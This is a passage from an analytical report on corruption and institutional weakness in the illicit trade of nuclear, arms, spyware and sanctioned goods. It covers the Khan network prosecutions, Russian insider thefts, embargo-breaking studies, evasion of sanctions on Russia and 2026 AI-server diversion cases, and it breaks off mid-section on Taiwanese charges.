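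Germany had suitable laws but struggled to get evidence into court. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* recounts that Lerch's first trial collapsed after the judges found that the government had withheld documents. Switzerland had extradited him only on condition that Germany drop a treason charge. Malaysia then refused to let Tahir travel to testify. It sent a written statement, which the court could not use because German law lets defendants cross-examine their accusers. South Africa would not send Lerch's associates, and American and British intelligence services were reluctant to share what they knew. Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* describes how prosecutors settled for a plea bargain over illegal exports of vacuum equipment.

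South African prosecutors met a similar obstacle. They asked for American experts, but the US government insisted on a closed trial, which South African law did not allow. The prosecutors accepted a plea agreement from Wisser instead of going to a trial that the Mail & Guardian had expected to last up to three years. In AFP's *South Africa praises conviction in nuke technology case* (2007), a South African diplomat nevertheless called this one of the first successful cases against the network.

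The Swiss case was the most serious failure because a capable government worked against its own prosecutors. The United States lobbied Switzerland to treat the Tinners, who had worked for the CIA, leniently. In 2007 the Swiss government refused to authorise charges over their dealings with foreign services and ordered the destruction of seized evidence, which Albright and Rietz put at about 900,000 files. It justified the order on security grounds, since the files included warhead designs. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), from the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, records that a magistrate recovered copies of some files and that others were lost for good. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that the order had missed.

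This was political protection without any known bribe, in a country few people would call corrupt. It also had a defensible purpose, since intelligence services cannot recruit smugglers if they let their informants go to prison afterwards. But the Swiss judges concluded that the Tinners had helped the CIA mainly for money and in the hope of escaping punishment, and criticised the sentences as too low. DW gives the brothers' terms as 50 and 41 months, which matched the time they had spent in custody awaiting trial.

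The judges presented evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, and suspected that some of the money remained hidden. These sums make it hard to accept Albright and Rietz's argument that the verdict still sends a strong deterrent message. Abdul Minty, a senior South African diplomat, warned that suppliers who escaped conviction could return to the trade. According to the Mail & Guardian, he told reporters that some affected countries had given international inspectors full support and others none.

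### Bunn's types of corruption

The Khan case combined several kinds of corruption. Bunn lists these separately among ten ways corruption can help a state or terrorist group towards a nuclear weapon.

| What the corrupt person does | Bunn's example |
|---|---|
| Sells designs, equipment or expertise | Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge engineer, sold Iraq designs and on-site help for millions of dollars |
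| Sells or steals sensitive materials | Iraq bought 100 tonnes of a special steel, enough by the buyer's estimate for 10,000 centrifuges |
| Helps others steal | A Russian shipyard worker told his brother where security was weak |
| Sells jobs that give access | Researchers could estimate the price of posts at Mayak, a Russian plutonium complex |
| Finances the deal | The Atlanta branch of an Italian state-owned bank paid for illicit Iraqi purchases |
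| Approves a forbidden export | A Russian customs official passed missile guidance equipment bound for Iraq |
| Lets goods cross a border | A border official reportedly helped a relative take stolen uranium into Georgia |
| Protects the network from police | Khan's contacts in Pakistan probably gave him warnings |
| Obstructs foreign security aid | A Russian official offered fast approval of security contracts for a few percent of their value |
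| Overlooks security faults | A Russian colonel reportedly sought bribes to ignore violations in a closed nuclear city |

Bunn considers the sale of technology the most common form, and the evidence for it is by far the strongest. The sellers were often people the usual controls no longer reached. Schaab and Bruno Stemmler, the engineer who recruited him for Iraq, had both left the same centrifuge firm bitter about their treatment. An export compliance department can monitor employees and shipments, but it has little control over a former engineer with drawings at home. Iraq sometimes avoided having to corrupt a seller by secretly buying into the company. It acquired the British toolmaker Matrix Churchill and a major share of a German firm that supplied centrifuge technology.

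There are far fewer documented cases of bribed licensing and customs officials, though Bunn suspects that they are more common than anyone knows. In the Russian missile case, the official first questioned the low declared value of the boxes, then let them through for a bribe. He may well have thought he was only helping the shipper underpay tax, as an inspector at Toamasina might have. Bunn finds no clear public evidence that a proliferation network has paid for police protection.

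Corruption can also slow a weapons programme. In Iraq, empire-building by technical leaders may have wasted effort on facilities such as Al Atheer, a weapons development site of about 35,000 square metres that looked far larger than needed. Khan's skimming from procurement contracts made Pakistan's programme more expensive, but there is no evidence that it delayed the bomb.

Much of what Khan sold to foreign customers was second-hand, and some was so poor that he had to send replacements. The CIA believed Libya had paid him $100 million, but the Libyans told American officials they had thought the price was $200 million. Libya lacked the engineers and institutions to use what it bought, and much of the equipment was barely unpacked. A buyer's weak state capacity can therefore protect the rest of the world, but Iran used the drawings and samples it got from Khan in the late 1980s to build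 a large enrichment programme.

### Corrupt insider or servant of the state?

Whether Khan's exports count as corruption depends on who authorised them. If his government ordered the sales, he was carrying out its policy, and better-paid guards or stricter auditors at the laboratory would have made no difference.

The official Pakistani position is that Khan acted without the government's senior leaders, and he took full responsibility on national television in 2004 (The Dispatch, 2021). Albright and Rietz broadly agree, concluding that he worked outside government authority in Libya and Iran and went beyond what the state had approved in North Korea. Lerch, a German middleman, reportedly opened the network's dealings with Iran in the 1980s by arranging designs and components for $10 million, of which he kept $3 million. This fits the view that Khan acted on his own, because a state running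 its own export programme would have had little reason to let a middleman take such a cut.

However, Khan withdrew his confession in 2008, claiming that the government had known everything and that President Pervez Musharraf had made him a scapegoat. Albright and Rietz give the retraction little credibility because he was trying to repair his reputation. The use of military aircraft to move the centrifuges is harder to dismiss. Bunn also reports strong suggestions that General Aslam Beg, then army chief, authorised the first transfers to Iran in order to build an alliance against the West. If so, the deal served Beg's strategy as well as making money for a middleman.

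*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, published in 2005, lists pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology among Khan's motives, alongside greed. Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), concludes that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, and that the balance between the two roles changed with the circumstances. Abbas, in *For Islam and against America*, argues that the motives and the people involved differed between Iran, North Korea and Libya, and even between stages of the same relationship.

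The mixed account fits the evidence best. Khan had official permission to spend secret money without oversight, because Pakistan's own programme required smuggling. That permission made private dealing easy and left later investigators unable to separate it from official business. Pakistan then kept outsiders from settling the matter. It refused to let the IAEA or foreign governments question Khan, who died in 2021, and Musharraf pardoned him with no mention of confiscating his fortune, according to the Arms Control Association. The US State Department declined to judge the pardon.

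### Thefts by insiders after the Soviet collapse

Unlike Pakistan's laboratory, many Russian nuclear sites in the early 1990s were short of money and armed guards. In 1993 an employee at the Sevmorput naval shipyard told his brother, a retired naval officer, about gaps in its security. The brother walked through a hole in the fence, snapped a padlock with a metal bar and took 4.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 20 percent, the lower limit for highly enriched uranium. No alarm sounded. Staff noticed hours later, and only because he had left the door partly open and the broken lock in the snow. The military prosecutor remarked that "potatoes were guarded better". Authorities recovered the uranium the following year.

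The employee betrayed his trust, but with a hole in the fence his information may hardly have mattered. Corruption and weak security were both present, and the fence would have been cheaper to fix. In other places the barriers existed, but guards took bribes to let people through. Russia's largest weapons facilities stand inside closed cities with fences and armed troops. Residents of one told American researchers that a guard would let someone in unchecked for a few dollars or a bottle of vodka. In 2006 President Putin dismissed a general responsible for law and order in these cities, reportedly for organising smuggling and handing out passes that exempted people and vehicles from inspection. Most of the contraband was probably cigarettes and pirated discs, but guards who let cars in unchecked would not have known if they carried something more dangerous.

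Few of the thieves had a buyer. Bunn found no public case in which a known buyer had persuaded an insider to steal plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A criminal case that surfaced in 2003 came close. A Russian businessman had offered $750,000 for plutonium on behalf of a foreign client and paid $50,000 in advance to two residents of Sarov, a closed weapons city. They had no plutonium but kept the money, and the businessman reported them to the security service for fraud. Undercover operations also make it harder to tell whether demand led to thefts. In 1994, police at Munich airport seized 363 grams of plutonium that German agents posing as buyers had offered to buy, and it is unclear whether the thieves already had the material or stole it because of the offer.

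Bunn thinks the patriotism of nuclear workers is the main reason so little material disappeared while security was poor and families were going hungry. That would be encouraging, since it suggests that people who take ordinary bribes may still refuse a bribe for nuclear material. This explanation is hard to test, because an accounting system too weak to prevent a theft may also fail to record it. In *Corrupting Nuclear Security*, Donnelly, Kovchegin and colleagues (2015) point out that nuclear organisations usually run anti-corruption work separately from the programmes that assess whether staff are reliable, and so may miss the employee whose problem is debt or greed.

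### Ukraine's missiles and Aum Shinrikyo's Russian contacts

Ukraine inherited a large stock of Kh-55 cruise missiles from the Soviet Union. They can fly more than 2,000 kilometres and were built to carry nuclear warheads. Their sale required an end-user certificate, in which the buyer's government confirms who will receive the weapons. In March 2005 Ukraine's prosecutor general, Svyatoslav Piskun, confirmed that arms dealers had sent 12 of the missiles to Iran and 6 to China, without warheads, several years earlier. The certificates named Russia as the recipient, which was plausible because Ukraine had lawfully given Russia hundreds of the same missiles to help pay off a gas debt.

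Asking Moscow directly might have exposed the certificate. The public record doesn't show whether people simply failed to ask or somebody had a reason not to. After a change of government, a member of parliament publicised the scheme and alleged that senior officials had taken part. Ukraine tried one businessman in a closed court. No one has proven which officials, if any, took money.

Buyers also included a religious group, Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The sect had built a large following in Russia in the early 1990s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, met senior Russian politicians, and the sect reportedly gave money to a foundation connected to Oleg Lobov, who became secretary of Russia's Security Council. The sect's chief buyer, Kiyohide Hayakawa, travelled to Russia repeatedly and bought various weapons and technology, including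 a military helicopter that went to Japan.

Access to officials did not get Aum everything it wanted. One of Hayakawa's notebooks contained a question about the cost of a nuclear warhead and several possible prices. The sect reportedly tried to arrange a meeting with Russia's atomic energy minister, Victor Mikhailov, to offer him $1 million for a warhead. Bunn calls the approach clumsy and certain to fail. The sect made its nerve gas in its own laboratories in Japan. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for the Center for a New American Security, described a chemical programme run largely by Aum's own scientists. An allegation at a trial in Japan that Lobov sold the sect technical papers on the gas rests on the testimony of one Aum leader.

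### Spyware for governments only: Mexico

Spyware suppliers offer a different safeguard, selling only to states. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone and gives the program's operator access to the messages, microphone and camera. The company says it sells to vetted government agencies for use against serious crime and terrorism, and Israel's defence ministry must license the exports. Mexico was one of its first customers. Licensing could establish that the buyer was a Mexican agency but could not control whose phone an employee of that agency later targeted.

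Private brokers handled much of the trade. In 2014 the federal attorney general's office bought Pegasus for about $32 million through a little-known Mexican company. In July 2021 the government of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador announced that it had found 31 contracts from his predecessor's term, and put spending on such spyware under the two previous administrations at about $61 million. The head of the finance ministry's intelligence unit said inflated invoices may have funded kickbacks to officials. The contracts are documented, but the kickbacks are an accusation by a government against its political opponents. They would fit a common pattern in which secrecy prevents auditors from checking prices.

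The evidence of misuse is much firmer, because it comes from the targets' phones. From 2017 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Mexican partners identified Pegasus attacks on journalists, lawyers, campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks, and international experts investigating the disappearance of 43 students. In 2022 the researchers reported new infections from 2019 to 2021, after López Obrador had promised that such spying would stop. Forensic traces of this kind identify the spyware and the victim, but seldom the person who ordered the attack. Mexican prosecutors brought one man, an employee of a private company, to trial on charges of spying on the journalist Carmen Aristegui, and a judge acquitted him in January 2024.

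The evidence that criminal groups have used Pegasus is weaker. In 2020 journalists working with Forbidden Stories, a network that continues the work of murdered reporters, quoted an unnamed American drug-enforcement official who believed that corrupt Mexican police had sold cartels access to surveillance technology. The phone number of Cecilio Pineda, a reporter killed by gunmen in 2017, appeared on a leaked list of possible Pegasus targets, but his phone had disappeared, so nobody could examine it. No published forensic evidence shows a cartel operating the software. The allegation is still plausible, because a gang without its own copy could pay one operator to add a number to an agency's target list, and the infection would look exactly like official use.

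### Cases that never came to light

Analysts can study only exposed cases, and exposure depends on how the control failed. As a hypothetical example, suppose that bribed officials and honest but ignorant ones each let 100 illicit shipments through. Investigators later discover ten of the shipments missed through ignorance but only two of those passed for bribes, because both sides of a bribe have reason to keep quiet. A reader of the published record would conclude that training officials was five times as urgent as preventing bribery, even though both problems let through the same number of shipments.

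The bias can also run the other way. Journalists and prosecutors prefer stories about bribery to stories about missing control lists, and intelligence services choose which operations to reveal. The known traffickers may also be the less competent ones. Bunn describes many known nuclear smugglers as comically disorganised, with no idea of price or buyer, and warns that professional criminals may avoid capture. AFP reported in 2007 that the IISS study had identified 40 of Khan's associates. Investigators were confident that none of them was still trading, but were less sure about the parts of the network they had never seen.

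The cases also don't show how often controls fail, because an official who refuses a bribe or a licensing officer who deters a buyer seldom leaves a public trace. Statistical studies can compare known leaks with the strength of institutions across countries, but they too miss leaks that nobody noticed.

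## Do countries with weaker institutions leak more?

Investors sometimes know about illegal sales that no inspector has found. *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2010) uses their share trading to look for breaches of United Nations arms embargoes. If a firm is secretly supplying a war, a sudden escalation should raise its expected profits, and people close to the firm should buy its shares. A firm that obeys the embargo gains nothing from the escalation and may lose a little, because the fighting delays legal sales.

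### Arms makers' share prices

DellaVigna and La Ferrara studied seven African countries and the former Yugoslavia, all under embargo at some point between 1990 and 2005. They identified 18 events during the embargoes that suddenly increased or reduced the fighting. For 153 listed arms makers, they measured the change in share price over the three days around each event, after subtracting the change predicted by movements in the national stock market. They then split the firms by whether perceived corruption in their home country, where they had their headquarters, was above or below the median.

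| Firm's home country | Average return when fighting worsened | Average return when fighting eased |
|---|---|---|
| Low corruption | −0.54% | +0.32% |
| High corruption | +1.06% | −0.49% |

In 13 of the 18 events, shares in the high-corruption group moved in the direction that illegal sales would predict. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 5 percent of the time. In the main estimate, the gap between the two groups was 1.15 percentage points. When DellaVigna and La Ferrara repeated the calculation with returns from up to 200 days before or after the events, only 1 of 396 repetitions gave a gap as large. The two groups also reacted alike to fighting in places without an embargo, which counts against several explanations other than illegal sales, such as firms in corrupt countries making the kinds of weapon that these wars use up.

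Based on the price movements, a typical firm in a high-corruption country earned an estimated $1 million to $3 million a year from selling arms into a war under embargo. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much an escalation raises demand for arms, which nobody has measured.

This is the best statistical evidence for the common belief, but it rests on 18 events, and a wider set of 35 gives an effect about half as large. It also depends on investors being right about which firms break embargoes. If they merely assumed that firms in corrupt countries do, share prices would move in the same way even if no firm had made an illegal sale. A firm in a less corrupt country might also sell through a middleman who keeps most of the profit, so that its share price hardly reacts.

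The result is an average, so it is weak evidence about any one firm. DellaVigna and La Ferrara also looked for companies whose shares had reacted suspiciously at least twice in the same conflict. They found 23 such cases, 14 involving firms in low-corruption countries, where most of the companies in the sample were based. In its reports on embargo breaches, the UN named mostly brokers and none of the 153 firms.

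It is also unclear whether corruption itself drives the result. DellaVigna and La Ferrara used it as a stand-in for how much a firm risks by breaking an embargo. When they sorted countries by how openly governments report their small arms exports, the gap was almost identical, at 1.14 points. A measure of how readily a country's managers pay bribes gave a weaker result. Poor scrutiny of arms exports therefore fits the evidence at least as well as bribery of officials does. Poverty does not explain the gap, which remained after they adjusted for income per head.

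### What the indices count

Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which DellaVigna and La Ferrara used to sort the firms, draws on expert surveys about how corrupt a country's public officials and politicians seem to be. The World Bank's "control of corruption" indicator also combines other people's assessments. Such scores are useful for broad comparisons, but they give one figure for a whole country, with no separate figure for the customs service or the licensing office. They also largely leave out the engineers, brokers and freight agents who did much of the work in the known nuclear cases.

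*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early and colleagues, 2011) compared national export-control systems and found that state capacity helped explain why some states had developed them further than others. This supports part of the common belief that countries with weaker institutions leak more, since a government without lawyers and technical staff will struggle to write a control list. But even a competent ministry's laws can go unenforced, and the study measured whether states had built controls, not whether goods got past them.

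Official data have a similar limit. The Security Council committee that oversees Resolution 1540 keeps a matrix of each country's laws and enforcement measures, and much of the content comes from the governments themselves. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attempt to go beyond these matrices in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, which ranks 200 countries and territories. The team checked many of the declared laws against the original texts, interviewed experts on particular countries, and used 104 indicators to score each country out of 1,300 points.

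The average score was 579. Twenty years after Resolution 1540 made controls compulsory, only 76 countries had a comprehensive law on exports of nuclear goods and related dual-use items. Rich exporting countries scored much higher than poor ones, so weaker states tend to have weaker controls. But some countries that smugglers have used, or are suspected of having used, also scored far above the average. The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, two hubs of the Khan network, rank 36th and 40th. Kazakhstan, Georgia and Armenia, which became suspected routes for sanctioned goods to Russia after 2022, rank 43rd, 44th and 49th.

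Malaysia's score partly reflects reform, because the country passed its export-control law after the Khan affair. The scoring method helps explain the others. In the enforcement category, countries earn points for, among other things, belonging to Interpol, having a border guard agency and having an extradition agreement with the United States or Britain. These are useful, but a country can have all three and still let shipments through uninspected. Albright and colleagues wanted to include more revealing indicators, such as whether officials can call on technical experts and whether intelligence agencies can detect smuggling networks, but governments seldom publish that information.

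The index also mainly measures nuclear and nuclear-related controls. Kazakhstan could have a sound law against exporting centrifuge parts and no law against re-exporting European computers to Russia, and its high score would still be accurate. Albright and colleagues give more weight to enforcement than to legislation, and they warn that even the top-ranked countries may have significant gaps, so a high rank does not mean that a country is a safe destination.

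The index already counts corruption and sanctions breaches, so a finding that high scorers are less corrupt or break fewer sanctions partly reflects how Albright and colleagues built the score. The score includes a country's place in the Corruption Perceptions Index and the share of firms that expect to give gifts for an import licence. Countries also lose points for breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea.

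*A Strategic Challenge* (2023), by the index's publisher, the Institute for Science and International Security, examined the earlier 2021/2022 scores of 31 countries that had helped to pass restricted goods to Russia or had supplied dual-use goods that its military used. It found weak points even in countries with strong control systems, and called the response "subpar" among even the most committed and able states. However, all 31 countries were included because of a known connection to the trade. Showing whether low scorers leak more would require a comparison with similar countries that had no such connection.

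### Why smugglers like places that work

A smuggler who hides behind a false buyer needs a company to act as that buyer. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested how easily a stranger could get a company that couldn't be traced to its owner. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to some 3,700 firms that set up companies in over 180 countries, and randomly varied what each email revealed about the customer. International standards require such firms to run know-your-customer checks. Firms in tax havens and developing countries were more likely to ask for proper identity documents than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

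This is unusually good evidence because it records what firms did when they thought a real customer was writing, rather than what experts think of their country. But the researchers did not go on to buy the companies, and a firm that never answered may have been suspicious or just busy. The experiment also tested private firms, not officials. American law at the time did not require company-formation agents to identify the real owner, so agents could skip the question without being bribed. By contrast, rich governments had spent years pressing many tax havens to tighten their rules.

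Illicit trade relies on more than company formation. In *Weak Links*, Stewart Patrick (2011) argued that the most fragile states make poor bases for traffickers in weapons of mass destruction. Regular shipping, banks that can transfer large sums and people who can handle precision equipment are hard to find in a collapsed state, and smugglers there also risk theft. In Dubai, the Khan network had excellent transport and banking as well as lax free-trade zones. Patrick relied on comparisons and known incidents rather than a count of diverted goods, so his evidence is also biased towards exposed networks.

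Albright and colleagues provide some support for him. They put 86 countries in a group with little potential to supply weapons technology and little importance for transshipment. Most of the world's weakest states are in it, including Somalia, which scored 27 points, and South Sudan, which scored −20. Yet 77 percent of the group had no person or firm on the American and European sanctions and screening lists that Albright and colleagues checked. They take this as a sign that these countries have mostly stayed out of known illicit weapons networks, but it may instead reflect how little the countries trade or how seldom American and European investigators look there.

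Some weak states do appear in the record. In the same group, 23 countries had taken part in breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea, and five of them, including Mozambique and Tanzania, were involved in military-related breaches. Albright and colleagues suggest that some countries did so because they needed the income or because a sanctioned supplier was cheaper, while others failed to notice what people on their territory were doing. Such a country can buy from North Korea or give it a convenient place to do business, yet be of little use to someone who wants to move delicate equipment.

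Part of the disagreement is over whether "more" means a larger share of shipments or a larger number. In an invented example, a trading hub handles 10,000 sensitive consignments a year and loses 1 percent of them, while a fragile state handles 40 and loses half. The hub leaks 100 consignments and the fragile state 20. An exporter considering a single sale should worry more about the fragile state, but a government with only one investigator to post abroad should choose the hub. National scores help with the first decision, but are of very little use for the second unless trade volume is also known.

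### Sanctioned goods for Russia since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created an unusually good test. The European Union, Britain, the United States, Japan and others restricted a long list of exports almost at once and with little notice, which gave many countries a sudden opportunity to act as intermediaries. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024), a later version of *The Eurasian Roundabout*, uses monthly trade records from 2017 to 2023 to examine which countries did so.

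Chupilkin and colleagues focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. Exports to these countries might have grown for ordinary reasons, such as a strong economy or a worldwide rise in demand for some product. So they made three comparisons at once: sanctioned goods against other goods, the months after sanctions against the months before, and these three countries against the rest of the world. An economic boom in Armenia would raise imports of both kinds of goods, so it would not affect the result.

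EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by roughly 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. Those countries' exports of sanctioned goods to Russia more than tripled relative to other products. Sanctioned and unsanctioned goods had followed similar trends before the war. The new supply routes appeared within two to four months.

Many of the goods never reached the countries named on the export papers. A lorry from Europe to Kyrgyzstan can drive through Russia, and its cargo can stay there. Chupilkin and colleagues compared the exports European countries recorded with the imports the destinations recorded. The two figures normally match closely. For vehicle parts sent to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, recorded imports had been between 89 and 110 percent of recorded exports, but in 2022 they dropped to 30 percent. Across all goods, more than $2 billion a year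 went missing on the way to the three countries in both 2022 and 2023, around half of the suspicious trade.

The quality of Kyrgyz or Armenian customs hardly mattered for these missing goods, because they disappeared inside Russia, whose government wanted them. No Kyrgyz or Armenian officer had a chance to inspect the cargo, miss it through lack of training or take a bribe. The country supplied a plausible address, and perhaps a company to act as the buyer.

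Scheckenhofer and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that seven current or former members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of ex-Soviet countries, increased their exports to Russia by over 400 percent in 2022. Such a surge can happen without any evasion, because producers who lose the Russian market sell more in other countries, and local producers there then sell more to Russia. They therefore also examine re-exports, goods that a country imports and sends on, which are a more direct sign of evasion. The missing cargoes are hard to explain as innocent trade.

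#### Geography and the customs union

Location mattered, but so did membership in the customs union with Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the drop in recorded imports relative to exports was about ten times larger for union members than for other neutral countries on the union's edge. They suggest this is because goods bound for a country outside the union have to leave it at a customs border, where somebody records whether they did. India, which trades heavily with both Europe and Russia but shares no border with the union, showed no significant increase in missing goods.

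Evidence from earlier embargoes is mixed on whether arms trade shifts to neighbouring countries. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, found that arms imports rise systematically in the countries around a conflict state under embargo. They consider this consistent with exporters shifting sales to those countries, from which weapons are easier to smuggle across the border. A government near a war may also buy weapons out of fear, so a rise in imports doesn't establish that the arms reached the embargoed state. Chupilkin and colleagues cite a 2022 study of small-arms embargoes that found no abnormal trade among the neighbours.

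#### Governments that did not join the sanctions

Whether the trade was legal mattered at least as much. In *Under the Radar*, Marat and Kupatadze (2023) studied import and export practices in Russia, Belarus, Georgia and Kazakhstan. They found that the new transit trade had very little effect on traditional organised crime in Georgia and Kazakhstan, because evading the sanctions was not illegal there. A Kazakh official who let European electronics continue to Russia was therefore not necessarily failing at his job.

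The same is true on a larger scale of China and Turkey, neither of which imposed sanctions. Their exports to Russia dipped in March and April 2022, then rose well above their previous level. By comparison, the extra sanctioned goods that Europe sent to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan replaced only about 10 percent of the lost direct exports to Russia. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced a third of sanctioned products and two thirds of strategic ones. The disruption was expensive for Russia, whose import prices rose 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022.

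The 10 percent average is a poor guide to whether controls keep a particular component from a weapons factory, because some products leaked much more than others. In more than 450 product categories, exports to the three customs-union members rose by over half as much as direct sales to Russia fell. For portable computers, they rose by more than direct sales fell.

The United Arab Emirates did not join the sanctions either, and American authorities have penalised firms there for supplying Russia. Weak institutions do not easily explain this, because the UAE is a capable state and in 2022 scored better on the Corruption Perceptions Index than several EU members. Inside the customs union, Kyrgyzstan scored far worse than Armenia, yet European exports to both rose to several times their earlier average. Three or four countries are too few to settle the matter, but whether the government had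 banned the trade and how easily goods could reach Russia from there predict these routes better than corruption or a lack of state capacity does.

#### Capacity, in exporting countries too

In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. Over that year, missing shipments of dual-use goods declined relative to those of unsanctioned goods, while missing shipments of industrial and luxury goods did not follow the same trend. Better institutions in Central Asia and the Caucasus are unlikely to explain the decline, since they would hardly have improved so quickly or affected only one class of product. The transit rule may not be the only cause, because the threat of American and European penalties against intermediaries was also growing.

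Banks also seem to have helped. Exporters of some goods usually ask for a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, and the banks on both sides must check who the customers are. The extra trade through the three countries was substantially smaller for these goods. This evidence comes from comparing products, not from an experiment, but it suggests that strict bank checks can partly make up for weak customs controls.

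The improvement was not complete or lasting. Exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*. These goods, which Western governments watch especially closely, range from capacitors to automated machine tools. The figures come from *Russia's Sanction Evasion Research 2025-2026*, which the Odessa Journal identifies as the work of the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington organisation. An increase in some categories doesn't show that the whole trade grew. Customs-union membership makes the trade easier but isn't required for it, since Uzbekistan is not a member.

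Exporting countries had problems too. The George W. Bush Institute counts the EU's limited enforcement capacity among the reasons Russia could weaken the sanctions. bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*, which reports figures from the Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, lists Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania and Switzerland as having strong overall export growth while most Western countries' exports fell. Latvia has the sixth-highest score on the Peddling Peril Index. Every missing cargo first passed through the customs of an EU member or Britain, although some of the Baltic goods probably came from elsewhere in Europe and an exporter may sincerely believe that his customer is in Bishkek.

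#### Where corruption fits

Several investigators give corruption a larger role. The Center for the Study of Democracy's *Strategic Corruption* (2026) argues that authoritarian states use captured institutions and secretive offshore finance to get round sanctions, and presents Russia as the leading case. GI ACE, an anti-corruption research programme, summarises related work by the same centre on the Western Balkans and the Black Sea region, describing shell companies, falsified documents and sanctioned firms that reappear under new names. These methods work even on honest officials who have no means of checking the papers, so they are evidence of fraud, and of bribery only where someone paid an official to ignore them.

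Bribery could easily have played a part without appearing in the trade figures. In 2022 the additional Western trade through Kyrgyzstan and Armenia was equivalent to 8 to 11 percent of each country's GDP. A government could leave trade on that scale alone for legitimate economic reasons or because officials hold shares in a haulage firm, and national trade totals would look the same either way. Researchers could identify the collusion at Toamasina because they had the individual declarations and knew which inspector had handled each one. Customs services seldom release such records.

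## How have AI chips reached barred buyers through third countries?

Prosecutors in AI chip smuggling cases have to describe particular orders, buyers and inspections, which national trade totals don't show. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds data-centre computers, called servers, around chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The case concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers.

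### A customer that bought more than it could store

Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that they directed a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly gave the manufacturer's compliance staff false records naming Company-1 as the end user. The prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026)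 identifies the three as its associates and says the company is not a defendant.

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe all of them as smuggled. Prosecutors give an amount for the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went to China. However, *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research institute Epoch AI, quotes the indictment as also alleging that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), the alleged front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. The size of the orders was a reason to ask questions, as it was when Karni wanted 200 spark gaps for a hospital.

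Supermicro and the US government both checked on the goods. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas, for the company's auditors in August 2025 and later reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the dummies. Prosecutors did not say in their announcement whether the Commerce inspectors were fooled. Either way, a lack of staff does not explain this failure, and the real servers were already gone, so the inspection could only have exposed the diversion after the fact.

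In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment had also accused him of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection. His plea doesn't establish anyone else's guilt. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, and that Chang was still a fugitive.

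The identities of Company-1 and its customers come from press reports. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, identified Company-1 as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of the end customers. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and that its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. Reuters could not reach OBON. The March indictment charges neither OBON nor Alibaba.

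If Bloomberg is right about OBON, the firm's link to a national programme would have made a very large order more believable. Such a link can also bring political protection. No public evidence shows that a Thai official shielded the firm, or that any Thai official was asked to investigate it before the Americans did.

### Help from inside, and a simple false declaration

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port of Keelung brought charges involving 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The accused include employees of Nvidia and Supermicro. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of accused at nine, while the headline of *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives eight.

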